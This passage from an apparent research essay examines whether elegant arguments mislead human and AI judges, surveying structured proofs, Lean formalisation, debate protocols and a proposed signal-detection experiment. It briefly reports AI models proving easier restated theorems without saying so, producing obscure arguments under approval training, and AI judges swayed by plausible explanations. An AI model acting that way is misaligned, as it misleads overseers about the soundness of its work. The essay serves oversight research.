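An overseer can also remove the polish from arguments before the judge reads them. One AI model rewrites every argument as short numbered statements in plain words, and another confirms that the new version makes the same claims. The judge reads only that version, so sound and flawed arguments are about equally polished.

No published experiment seems to have tested this. In the detective debates, rewriting one side's speeches swayed verdicts, which suggests that this could help. But those rewrites were specially selected, and ordinary arguments probably contain less to undo.

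The main danger is that the rewriter repairs the argument. A model that knows geometry might add a proof that a best curve exists, and the judge would then assess an argument Steiner never gave. If the rewriter repairs 20 of every 100 flawed arguments without saying so, those 20 may pass however careful the judge is, and a developer who trains on the verdicts will reward the original gaps. Overseers could measure this by planting known flaws and counting how many survive rewriting.

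Rewriting an argument as plain numbered statements doesn't change its economy or unity. Perron's argument would still be a few lines long and rely only on squaring. The rewrite would expose its missing premise only if somebody had to justify the first statement.

### Lamport's structured proofs

In *How to Write a 21st Century Proof* (2011), the computer scientist Leslie Lamport proposes rules that require this. Each step of a structured proof has a number and its own short proof, which cites the facts it uses. If a step needs more explanation, the writer adds numbered steps one level down, which readers can skip. The last step must be the statement that the writer set out to prove.

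Lamport tries this on a four-sentence proof from Michael Spivak's textbook *Calculus* that a function f increases on an interval if its slope is positive throughout. Spivak takes two points a < b in the interval. By the mean value theorem, the slope somewhere between them equals the average slope, (f(b) − f(a))/(b − a). Since that slope is positive, f(b) is greater than f(a).

Under Lamport's rules, the opening sentence of Spivak's proof needs a proof that the interval contains two points a and b with a < b. None is possible, because Spivak's definition allows an interval with one point or none. The flaw is easy to repair. A function is increasing if f(b) > f(a) for every such pair, so the proof should begin by saying that it is enough to assume a pair and derive f(b) > f(a). Lamport then asks why the mean value theorem applies. The theorem requires f to be continuous, which follows from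 a result 36 pages earlier that Spivak's proof does not mention. Adding a reason for each step made the proof about 40 per cent longer on the page.

The same rules would stop Perron's argument at its first line, because nobody can prove that a largest positive integer exists. They would also expose the gaps in Steiner's and Dirichlet's arguments, which both assume that a best case exists. Kempe's mistake is harder to catch this way. He could have justified every step by citing his two colour exchanges, each valid on its own, and a reader would still have had to ask whether they interfere with each other.

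The evidence that the method works comes mostly from Lamport's own experience. By writing a structured proof, he rediscovered an error in a well-known topology textbook. A mathematician who looked for the same error by writing a structured proof missed it at first, and found it only while typing up his proof for Lamport to read. Lamport concludes that structured proofs make it possible to eliminate errors but do not guarantee it. His evidence for how much mathematics needs such treatment is also thin. In an essay in *Mathematical Proof Between Generations* (2022), he writes that about a third of published papers contain significant errors, but in 2011 he had said that the evidence for a "significant fraction" was anecdotal.

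Structured proofs can be hard to read. One referee found a set of Lamport's very detailed proofs "very tedious" and complained that they did not separate trivial manipulations from surprising ones, though another found the structure very helpful. The first referee's complaint is reasonable, because a reader with limited time needs to know where the difficulty lies, although Lamport calls the common objections to his method essentially emotional. His remedy is to add a short sketch of the idea before any proof that needs one. Few mathematicians seem persuaded. In a note on *How to Write a 21st Century Proof*, Lamport recalls that an audience of mathematicians listened calmly but was "still not ready to try" the method.

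An AI author can write a plausible reason for every step, so somebody still has to check the reasons. When Kenton and colleagues required short numbered steps, training against their AI judge went worse. *Smart Proofs via Smart Contracts* (2021) assumes that a mathematician who sees a small part of a structured proof can tell with high confidence whether the whole can be completed. Obfuscated arguments are a reason to doubt this assumption for AI-written proofs. *Dependency Graphs of Mathematical Arguments* (2026) points out that the order of a paper's pages may not match the order in which results depend on one another, and that a calculation in an appendix may support the main theorem. An overseer who can check only a few steps could use a map of these dependencies to start with the steps on which most of the others rely.

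### Formal proof in Lean

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs that a computer can check. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been "exhaustively checked at the level of the foundations of math". Hales's examples include the four-colour theorem and Fermat's last theorem. Elegance doesn't affect whether a proof passes Lean's checker, so nobody has to decide how much to discount it.

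If the checker has no relevant bug, a successful check shows that the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, but not that the statement means what the author says it means. For example, Lean would accept the true conditional behind Perron's argument, and someone would still have to notice the "if". A formula with a minus sign may also not mean what its author intended, because Lean defines 2 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on).

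AI authors make such mismatches more likely. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, describes models that restate a problem in an easier form and prove that version without showing that the two are equivalent. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45 per cent of the papers in OpenAI's release came with Lean code, but none of the three that OpenAI withdrew in October 2026 did. However, according to a passage from the same post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), the code for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main result. Xena recommends several tests for AI-written Lean code, and noted in November that nobody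 had yet run them systematically on this release.

*A New Style of Proof for Mathematics* (Farmer, 2018) recommends checking for misstated theorems by testing them on special cases, comparing them with known results, or seeing whether a similar proof establishes a similar theorem. The last check works on Perron's argument that 1 is the largest positive integer. Let N be the largest even positive integer. Its square is even and larger, which is a contradiction, so there is no such number. Because 1 is odd, it can't appear to be the answer here, and the false assumption that a largest number exists is easy to see.

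Formal proof used to take too much work for most papers. In the Zulip Chat Archive's *Discussion* (November 2025), the mathematician Emily Riehl defended a proposal to hold AI-generated proofs to a stricter standard than human ones. Another participant, Timothy Chow, noted that two mathematicians had needed several days to formalise one simple fact. He warned that if a standard is too hard to meet, people will lie about using AI. As a compromise, Tao suggested that authors formalise only the most intricate part of a proof and justify the rest in the usual way.

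Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own results. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, formalised a proof that spans thousands of journal pages, using 43.1 million lines of code. They found a problem in one published argument and took a different route. A formal proof can therefore confirm a theorem without confirming the written argument for it, so an overseer who rewards a model's written argument because the Lean version passed may be rewarding an argument with a gap in it.

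Formalizing mathematics quickly also carries a risk. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort but warn that a poorly executed one would be more likely to do lasting damage than just waste resources.

### Arguments that cannot be formalised

Lean cannot establish that a drug trial was well run or that a plan for supervising an AI system will work. It could check whether such a conclusion follows from stated premises, leaving people to judge the premises. Overseers can also use Farmer's cross-checks, for example by asking whether the same reasoning would have recommended a plan that is known to have failed.

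People will judge some premises wrongly, and UK AISI has proposed a form of debate that allows for this. Suppose people answer at most 1 per cent of a pool of 100,000 questions wrongly, but nobody knows which ones. One debater argues for a claim, which stands only if the argument survives after the opponent changes the human answers to any 1,000 questions. An argument with independent support from 5,000 answers might survive, but one that depends on a single answer would not, because the opponent would change that answer. The protocol protects against hidden errors, but it also rejects sound arguments that depend on a few judgements, including many elegant ones.

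It is also unclear which questions the pool should include. People may do well on the questions they normally see and badly on the strange ones that trained debaters choose. A reader of UK AISI's proposal asked how to measure the error rate when the right answers are unknown. The reply suggested comparing people's answers with those of larger, more expert teams. It also suggested raising the allowance for error until the system stops making progress, then lowering it slightly. That would keep the system useful, but it would not show that the allowance was large enough to be safe.

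### The price of a stricter standard

When none of these methods is practical, an overseer might hold elegant arguments to a stricter standard. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 elegant arguments are flawed, and the stricter standard lowers the acceptance rate from 42 to 30 per cent for flawed arguments and from 88 to 80 per cent for sound ones.

Under the stricter standard, the overseer accepts 30 flawed arguments instead of 42, and 720 sound ones instead of 792. That is 12 more flawed arguments rejected and 72 more sound ones, so the change is worthwhile only if accepting a flawed argument does more than six times as much harm as rejecting a sound one. The share of accepted arguments that are sound rises only from 95 to 96 per cent.

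The break-even point depends heavily on how many arguments are flawed. The table keeps the same acceptance rates.

| Flawed arguments among 1,000 | Flawed arguments stopped | Sound arguments lost | Wrong rejections that one false acceptance must outweigh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1 | about 79 | 66 |
| 100 | 12 | 72 | 6 |
| 500 | 60 | 40 | 0.67 |

A penalty that made sense for an unreliable model can therefore block many good proposals for each bad one it stops once the model improves. It may still be worthwhile where one bad approval could do more harm than losing 66 good proposals, as with software for a power station.

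### The case against discounting

A clear argument is easier to check. If an author states the main idea and says where the difficulty lies, a reader can go straight to the step most likely to fail. A judge who marks down such arguments discourages the writing that makes errors easiest to find.

Penalising elegance in training is riskier than penalising it in a single verdict, because the model adapts to the penalty. If a developer subtracts reward for brevity and clear organisation, the model can recover the lost reward by writing longer, more tangled arguments. The almost unintelligible solutions in Kirchner and colleagues' experiments show how obscurity hinders human judges, but not how much obscurity a penalty on elegance would cause. Their later method, which trains models to write checkable solutions, rewards clarity only when it helps a judge reach the right verdict.

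An overseer can avoid some of this harm by discounting only polish. Lamport thinks the beauty of a proof lies "in its logical structure, not in its prose", and he uses chains of equations when he can because he finds them elegant. His rules remove literary polish but keep the governing idea.

### Less belief or more checking

Elegance is a reason to trust an argument less only if flawed arguments are elegant more often than sound ones. Extra checking can be worthwhile even when an argument is very likely sound, if acting on a mistake would do serious harm and the check has a reasonable chance of catching it.

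In the invented example, the original standard accepts 834 arguments, 42 of them flawed. Suppose the overseer keeps that standard but gives each accepted argument a second, closer check, which catches half of the flawed ones and wrongly rejects 1 per cent of the sound ones. This stops 21 flawed arguments and loses about eight sound ones, a much better result than the stricter standard gave. But at ten minutes per argument, the second check takes 139 hours, or between six and seven hours for each flawed argument stopped.

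The overseer can reduce that burden by focusing the check on what readers tend to miss in an elegant argument. A reader who has already followed every line of a short argument gains little by rereading it, and would do better to list everything the argument assumes to exist and ask for a proof that each one exists.

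## An experiment to separate the views

None of the studies of mathematicians, debates and AI judges varied an argument's elegance while keeping its correctness fixed. An experimenter could do this by writing an elegant and a plain version of each argument, some sound and some flawed, and counting how often judges accept each version. Judges who reject an argument would also say what is wrong with it, because they could reject a flawed argument for a bad reason.

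### Six versions of each argument

For each theorem, the experimenter would write a sound argument, one with a false step and one with a missing step, all in both an elegant and a plain version. Euclid's proof about the primes shows how. It has four steps:

1. Take any finite list of primes, multiply them together and add 1.
2. Dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1.
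3. The result, like every whole number above 1, has a prime factor.
4. That factor is not on the list.

The experimenter plants a false step by replacing step 3 with the claim that the result is prime. This claim is false because the list 3, 5 gives 16, which is not prime. The experimenter creates a missing step by deleting step 3. A real experiment would need a less familiar theorem and a more serious gap, since any mathematician can easily supply step 3.

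The elegant version opens with the main idea, that any list of primes can be used to build a number whose prime factors are all missing from the list. It then goes through the steps in a few smooth sentences. The plain version goes through the same steps in the same order, but it repeats each result before using it, without ever explaining how the steps are connected.

Independent raters would then compare the two versions for economy, unity, polish and ease of reading. If they found the elegant version smoother but no more unified, the experiment would be testing only polish. Comparing versions in pairs should work better than scoring each one separately. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, a study of AI-written proofs, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) found that an AI judge matched people's preferences 82 to 85 per cent of the time when it compared two proofs, but only about 66 per cent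 when it scored each proof from 0 to 10. The study's human annotators agreed with one another 83 per cent of the time about which proof was more elegant, but only 58 per cent of the time about which was more concise, when guessing would have given about 50.

### Varying economy

Economy is the hardest part of elegance to vary, because an argument with fewer steps usually has different content. When Petrov and colleagues asked models for much shorter proofs, the share of problems with a correct and complete solution fell by a median of 10.9 percentage points, as models skipped difficult steps or asserted them without proof. Making the elegant versions this way would introduce gaps into arguments that are supposed to be sound.

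It is safer to keep the steps fixed and vary only the repetition. ProofRank, the set of tests that Petrov and colleagues built, includes a measure of wordiness. A model cuts as many words from a proof as it can without changing the argument, and the score is the original length divided by the shortened length. Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs averaged 3.5, so most of their words were unnecessary. The experimenter could use this score to confirm that the plain version is wordier. But about 6 per cent of the shortened proofs were not fully equivalent to the originals, so experts would still have to compare each elegant version with its plain one, step by step.

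This procedure varies how wordy an argument is, but not how many steps it needs. To study the number of steps, the experimenter could plant flaws in two known proofs of the same theorem, one short and one long. Those proofs would also differ in their ideas, so the results would be weaker evidence about economy and should be reported separately.

### Material with known errors

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) could supply some of the arguments. It contains five collections of flawed reasoning, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban. One has 95 problems based on university-level theorems, each with a sound solution in numbered steps and a flawed one whose first error is marked. Another has 191 difficult science questions, and experts revised most of its flawed solutions to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert.

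These flaws are mostly false steps that lead to wrong answers. Only four of the 95 flawed theorem solutions reach the right answer, so a judge could catch most of the others by checking only the answer. Researchers would have to write new arguments like Steiner's, which have a true conclusion and a missing step. Such arguments may also be harder to judge, because in the programming collection AI models and people often overlooked subtle errors in explanations that reached the right verdict.

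*BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2026) instead provides 501 plausible but false theorems, which a model produced by altering competition problems and a former International Mathematical Olympiad medallist checked and refined. GPT-5 tried to prove 28.5 per cent of them. The errors in such attempts are more realistic than planted ones, but experts would have to find and mark each error before the experiment could use the attempts.

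### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory provides separate measures of how well a judge can tell sound arguments from flawed ones and how readily the judge accepts arguments in general. In this model, each argument gives the judge an impression of soundness, which is stronger on average for sound arguments but varies from one argument to the next. The judge accepts an argument if the impression is above a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions that sound and flawed arguments give, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A negative c means that the judge is inclined to accept.

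Researchers calculate both from the two acceptance rates:

d′ = z(share of sound arguments accepted) − z(share of flawed arguments accepted)

c = −½ × [z(share of sound arguments accepted) + z(share of flawed arguments accepted)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.842 and z(0.3) is −0.524. A judge who accepts 80 per cent of sound arguments and 30 per cent of flawed ones has a c of −0.16 and a d′ of 0.842 + 0.524, or 1.37, whereas guessing gives a d′ of 0.

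The formulas don't work if a judge accepts all or none of the arguments of one kind, because z is then infinite. A common remedy, used in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), is to add 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the total. A judge who accepts ten out of ten then counts as accepting 10.5 out of 11, or 95 per cent.

### Three possible results

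Suppose judges accept 80 per cent of the plain sound arguments and 30 per cent of the plain flawed ones. The table shows three possible results for the elegant versions.

| Versions | Sound accepted | Flawed accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| Elegant, if elegance makes judges lenient | 88% | 42% | 1.38 | −0.49 |
| Elegant, if elegance helps judges | 88% | 30% | 1.70 | −0.33 |
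| Elegant, if elegance misleads judges | 80% | 42% | 1.04 | −0.32 |

Leniency lowers the criterion c and leaves d′ almost unchanged. The judges accept more arguments, both sound and flawed, but are about as good at telling them apart. The other two results have almost the same c, so c alone cannot distinguish them.

Accuracy would be a poor substitute for these measures, because the same leniency lowers it from 75 to 73 per cent if half the arguments are flawed but raises it from 78 to 82 per cent if a fifth are flawed.

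In the closest existing experiment, AI judges became more lenient when answers came with an explanation. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, had 14 AI models judge answers to questions about images, with and without a written explanation. An ordinary explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers from 58 to 70 per cent and of right answers from 77 to 87 per cent. The criterion fell by 0.39, with no clear average change in d′. Raters also scored 41 kinds of persuasive explanation for how rhetorical they were, and the more rhetorical kinds misled judges no more than the others. This suggests that polish may matter less than giving any plausible reason. But the experiment compared an explanation with none, so it provides little evidence on how an elegant explanation compares with a plain one.

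Presentation can also make judges stricter. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five AI models check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. The models judged each recommendation alone and with a shorter or longer account of the checks the recommending assistant had supposedly made. When the reviews did not name the restaurant, adding a detailed account raised wrong rejections from 39 to 60 per cent, while the models still caught nearly every flawed recommendation. However, the models could always see the review that exposed the flaw, whereas a judge cannot see a step that an argument leaves out.

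Some evidence suggests that ease of processing can help people judge. Trippas, Handley and Verde (2014), in *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning*, found that people reasoned less accurately about short logical arguments when the text was harder to read. *High fluency can improve recognition sensitivity based on learned metacognitive expectations* reports a memory experiment in which people were better at telling old sequences from new ones when the sequences were easy to process (d′ of 0.93, compared with 0.42 for other sequences), with no change in response bias. Both experiments varied ease of processing, not the economy or unity of an argument.

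The experimenter should analyse false steps and missing steps separately. Clear writing might make a false step easier to see and a missing one easier to overlook. If the two flaws were equally common, and acceptance fell from 30 to 20 per cent for false steps but rose from 30 to 40 per cent for missing ones, the combined rate would stay at 30 per cent and elegance would seem to have no effect.

### How many judgements

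Researchers usually plan for 80 per cent power, an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists, using a two-sided test that gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time when there is no effect. By that standard, detecting a rise in false acceptance from 30 to 42 per cent takes about 250 independent judgements of plain flawed arguments and 250 of elegant ones. Detecting a rise of 8.6 points, the effect rewriting had in the detective debates, takes about 480 of each.

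Those numbers are enough to show that judges accept more flawed arguments, but too small to show why. With 250 judgements in each of the four cells (sound and flawed, elegant and plain), the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in d′ extends about 0.35 either way. The helpful and misleading results in the table each differ from the baseline by only about 0.33, so the experiment could easily fail to distinguish leniency from deception. Detecting a change of that size takes nearly 600 judgements per cell. With 1,000 per cell, the interval extends about 0.18 either way, which is narrow enough to show that d′ has hardly changed.

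These figures assume that every judgement comes from a different person reading a different argument. In practice, each judge would read several arguments, and one judge's verdicts tend to be similar because some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose each judge contributes four judgements to a cell, and two verdicts by the same judge have a correlation of 0.2. The experimenter then needs 250 × (1 + 3 × 0.2), or 400, judgements to learn as much as from 250 independent ones. Having each judge read both elegant and plain arguments recovers some of the lost precision, because the judge's general leniency affects both.

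Reusing arguments causes a similar problem that adding judges does not solve. If the effect of elegance varies between theorems with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, this variation alone leaves a margin of error of about nine points with ten theorems, even with a million judges. With 60 theorems, the margin is about four points.

Brysbaert and Stevens (2018) point out in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* that most formulas for planning an experiment ignore the choice of materials. They recommend at least 1,600 observations per condition for reaction-time experiments, for example 40 people responding to 40 items. More items cannot fully make up for too few people. For one effect in perception research, *Published estimates of group differences in multisensory integration are inflated* calculates that the number of participants required falls from 450 with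 one stimulus to 300 with two, but only to 205 with sixteen. An online calculator by Jake Westfall, used in *The impact of vividness of visual imagery*, handles designs of this kind once a pilot study has shown how much verdicts vary between judges and between items.

A reasonable plan would use 60 theorems and 250 judges. Each judge would read 16 arguments, never two versions of the same one. Eight would be sound, four would have a false step and four would have a missing step, with half of each kind elegant. This would give 1,000 judgements in each of the four main cells. At five minutes per argument, the judges would spend about 330 hours reading in total.

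### Different judges and a discounting method

Researchers could give the same arguments to mathematicians, people without mathematical training and AI models. The arguments would have to be simple enough for lay judges to follow but hard enough that mathematicians miss some flaws, so a pilot study should set the difficulty and time limit. AI judges cost little to run, but a hundred verdicts from one model can't be counted as verdicts from a hundred independent judges. Chen and colleagues ran each case three times and treated the results as repeated measurements of that case.

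It would matter whether each group could name the flaw. The AI overseers in Chen and colleagues' experiment identified the actual problem in 98 per cent of the flawed recommendations they rejected. Recchia and colleagues used harder material and found that GPT-4o was about as good as stronger models at telling flawed science solutions from sound ones, but considerably worse at identifying the error.

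Another group of judges could use a discounting method, such as listing everything an argument assumes to exist before giving a verdict. The method works if it raises d′ and narrows the gap between elegant and plain versions. If it only raises c, it has just made judges stricter, and they will reject more sound arguments too. Training can improve sensitivity on other tasks. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that a lesson on spotting AI-generated images raised d′ by 0.36 without a statistically significant change in c.

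The method would need to be tested on each AI judge separately. When Cai and colleagues told models to judge conservatively, the rate at which one model rejected wrong answers rose by 22.7 percentage points, while another's fell by one point.

### Authors before and after training for approval

An experiment with planted flaws cannot show whether elegance is evidence of soundness, because the experimenter has made sound and flawed arguments equally elegant. Researchers would need to test arguments as they were originally written. A model could write arguments for the same problems before and after training for approval. Specialists would grade each argument as sound or flawed, and other people would rate its elegance without knowing the grade. The results would show how often sound arguments are elegant and how often flawed ones are, which are the two rates that Bayes' rule requires. Training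 a copy of the model for correctness for the same length of time would show whether any change came from rewarding approval or from further training of any kind.

The number of arguments needed depends on how informative elegance is. If 50 per cent of sound arguments and 20 per cent of flawed ones are elegant, about 40 of each are enough to detect the difference. If training raises the rates to 90 and 85 per cent, detecting the smaller difference takes nearly 700 of each.

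ProofRank gives early evidence that simplicity may be a bad sign in AI-written proofs. Petrov and colleagues normally compared only correct solutions. When they included wrong ones, the five most accurate models did worse in 18 of 20 comparisons on measures such as conciseness and simplicity, while the eight less accurate models did better in 26 of 32. Wrong solutions to a problem often looked simpler than right ones, partly because some were only high-level sketches. If readers also found these solutions more elegant, elegance would be evidence that an AI-written proof is wrong. But Petrov and colleagues did not rate elegance in this comparison or study how training for approval affected it.

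### What each view predicts

| View | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Elegance is evidence of truth | Sound arguments are elegant more often than flawed ones | No such difference, even before training for approval |
| Ease is mistaken for truth | Judges accept more elegant arguments, sound and flawed alike, and most of all those that are easiest to read | No rise in acceptance of flawed arguments, or a clear rise in d′ |
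| It depends on selection | Sound arguments are elegant more often before training for approval, and the difference shrinks afterwards | A difference that survives training which clearly raises approval, or no difference before it |

Leniency toward elegant arguments would support the second view's account of how judges think but would not refute the first view, because a judge who has learned that elegant arguments are usually sound would also accept more of them.

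If unity raised acceptance even among versions that raters found equally easy to read, ease of reading could not fully explain the effect. If elegance raised d′, overseers could check elegant arguments better, so they would have a reason to ask for them even if elegance were no evidence of soundness.

### Main threats to the experiment

Judges who know a theorem may accept a bad proof of it because they know the conclusion is true. Psychologists call this belief bias. *Memory, reasoning, and categorization* illustrates it with two arguments of the same invalid form. The first argues that no addictive things are inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. People often accept it. The second swaps "cigarettes" and "addictive things" and concludes that some cigarettes are not addictive, which people usually reject. The experimenter should therefore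 choose obscure theorems, ask judges beforehand how likely each statement is to be true, and include some false statements. AI judges may have seen almost any published theorem in training, so new or altered statements are safer for them.

The share of flawed arguments is also unrealistic. Half the arguments in the experiment would be flawed, while an overseer of a good model might see one flawed argument in twenty, and people who expect errors look harder for them. During the work on FindTheFlaws, Recchia and colleagues began telling clinicians that a model got only 20 per cent of its medical answers right. One clinician's agreement with the model then fell from 69 to 58 per cent, although the other clinicians' agreement hardly changed. At a realistic rate of one in twenty, collecting 250 judgements of flawed arguments would take 5,000 judgements in all. An easier check is to tell different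 groups of judges different rates. *Represented but misread* (2026) did this with AI models, telling them that 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the texts they were classifying were AI-written. The stated rate should change a judge's criterion but not d′. If it changed the effect of elegance on d′, the experiment's result could not safely be applied to ordinary oversight.

Rewriting can also repair a flaw or draw attention to it. To prevent this, the experimenter should keep the sentence with the false step identical in both versions, along with the sentences on either side of a missing step. Experts who know where the flaw is should then confirm that it is still there and equally serious. Experts may disagree about where an argument first goes wrong, so two of them should mark each flaw independently. The sound arguments need checking too, and Lean could verify their steps before anyone rewrites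 them. Several writers should prepare the versions, because a single writer's plain style might just be bad writing.
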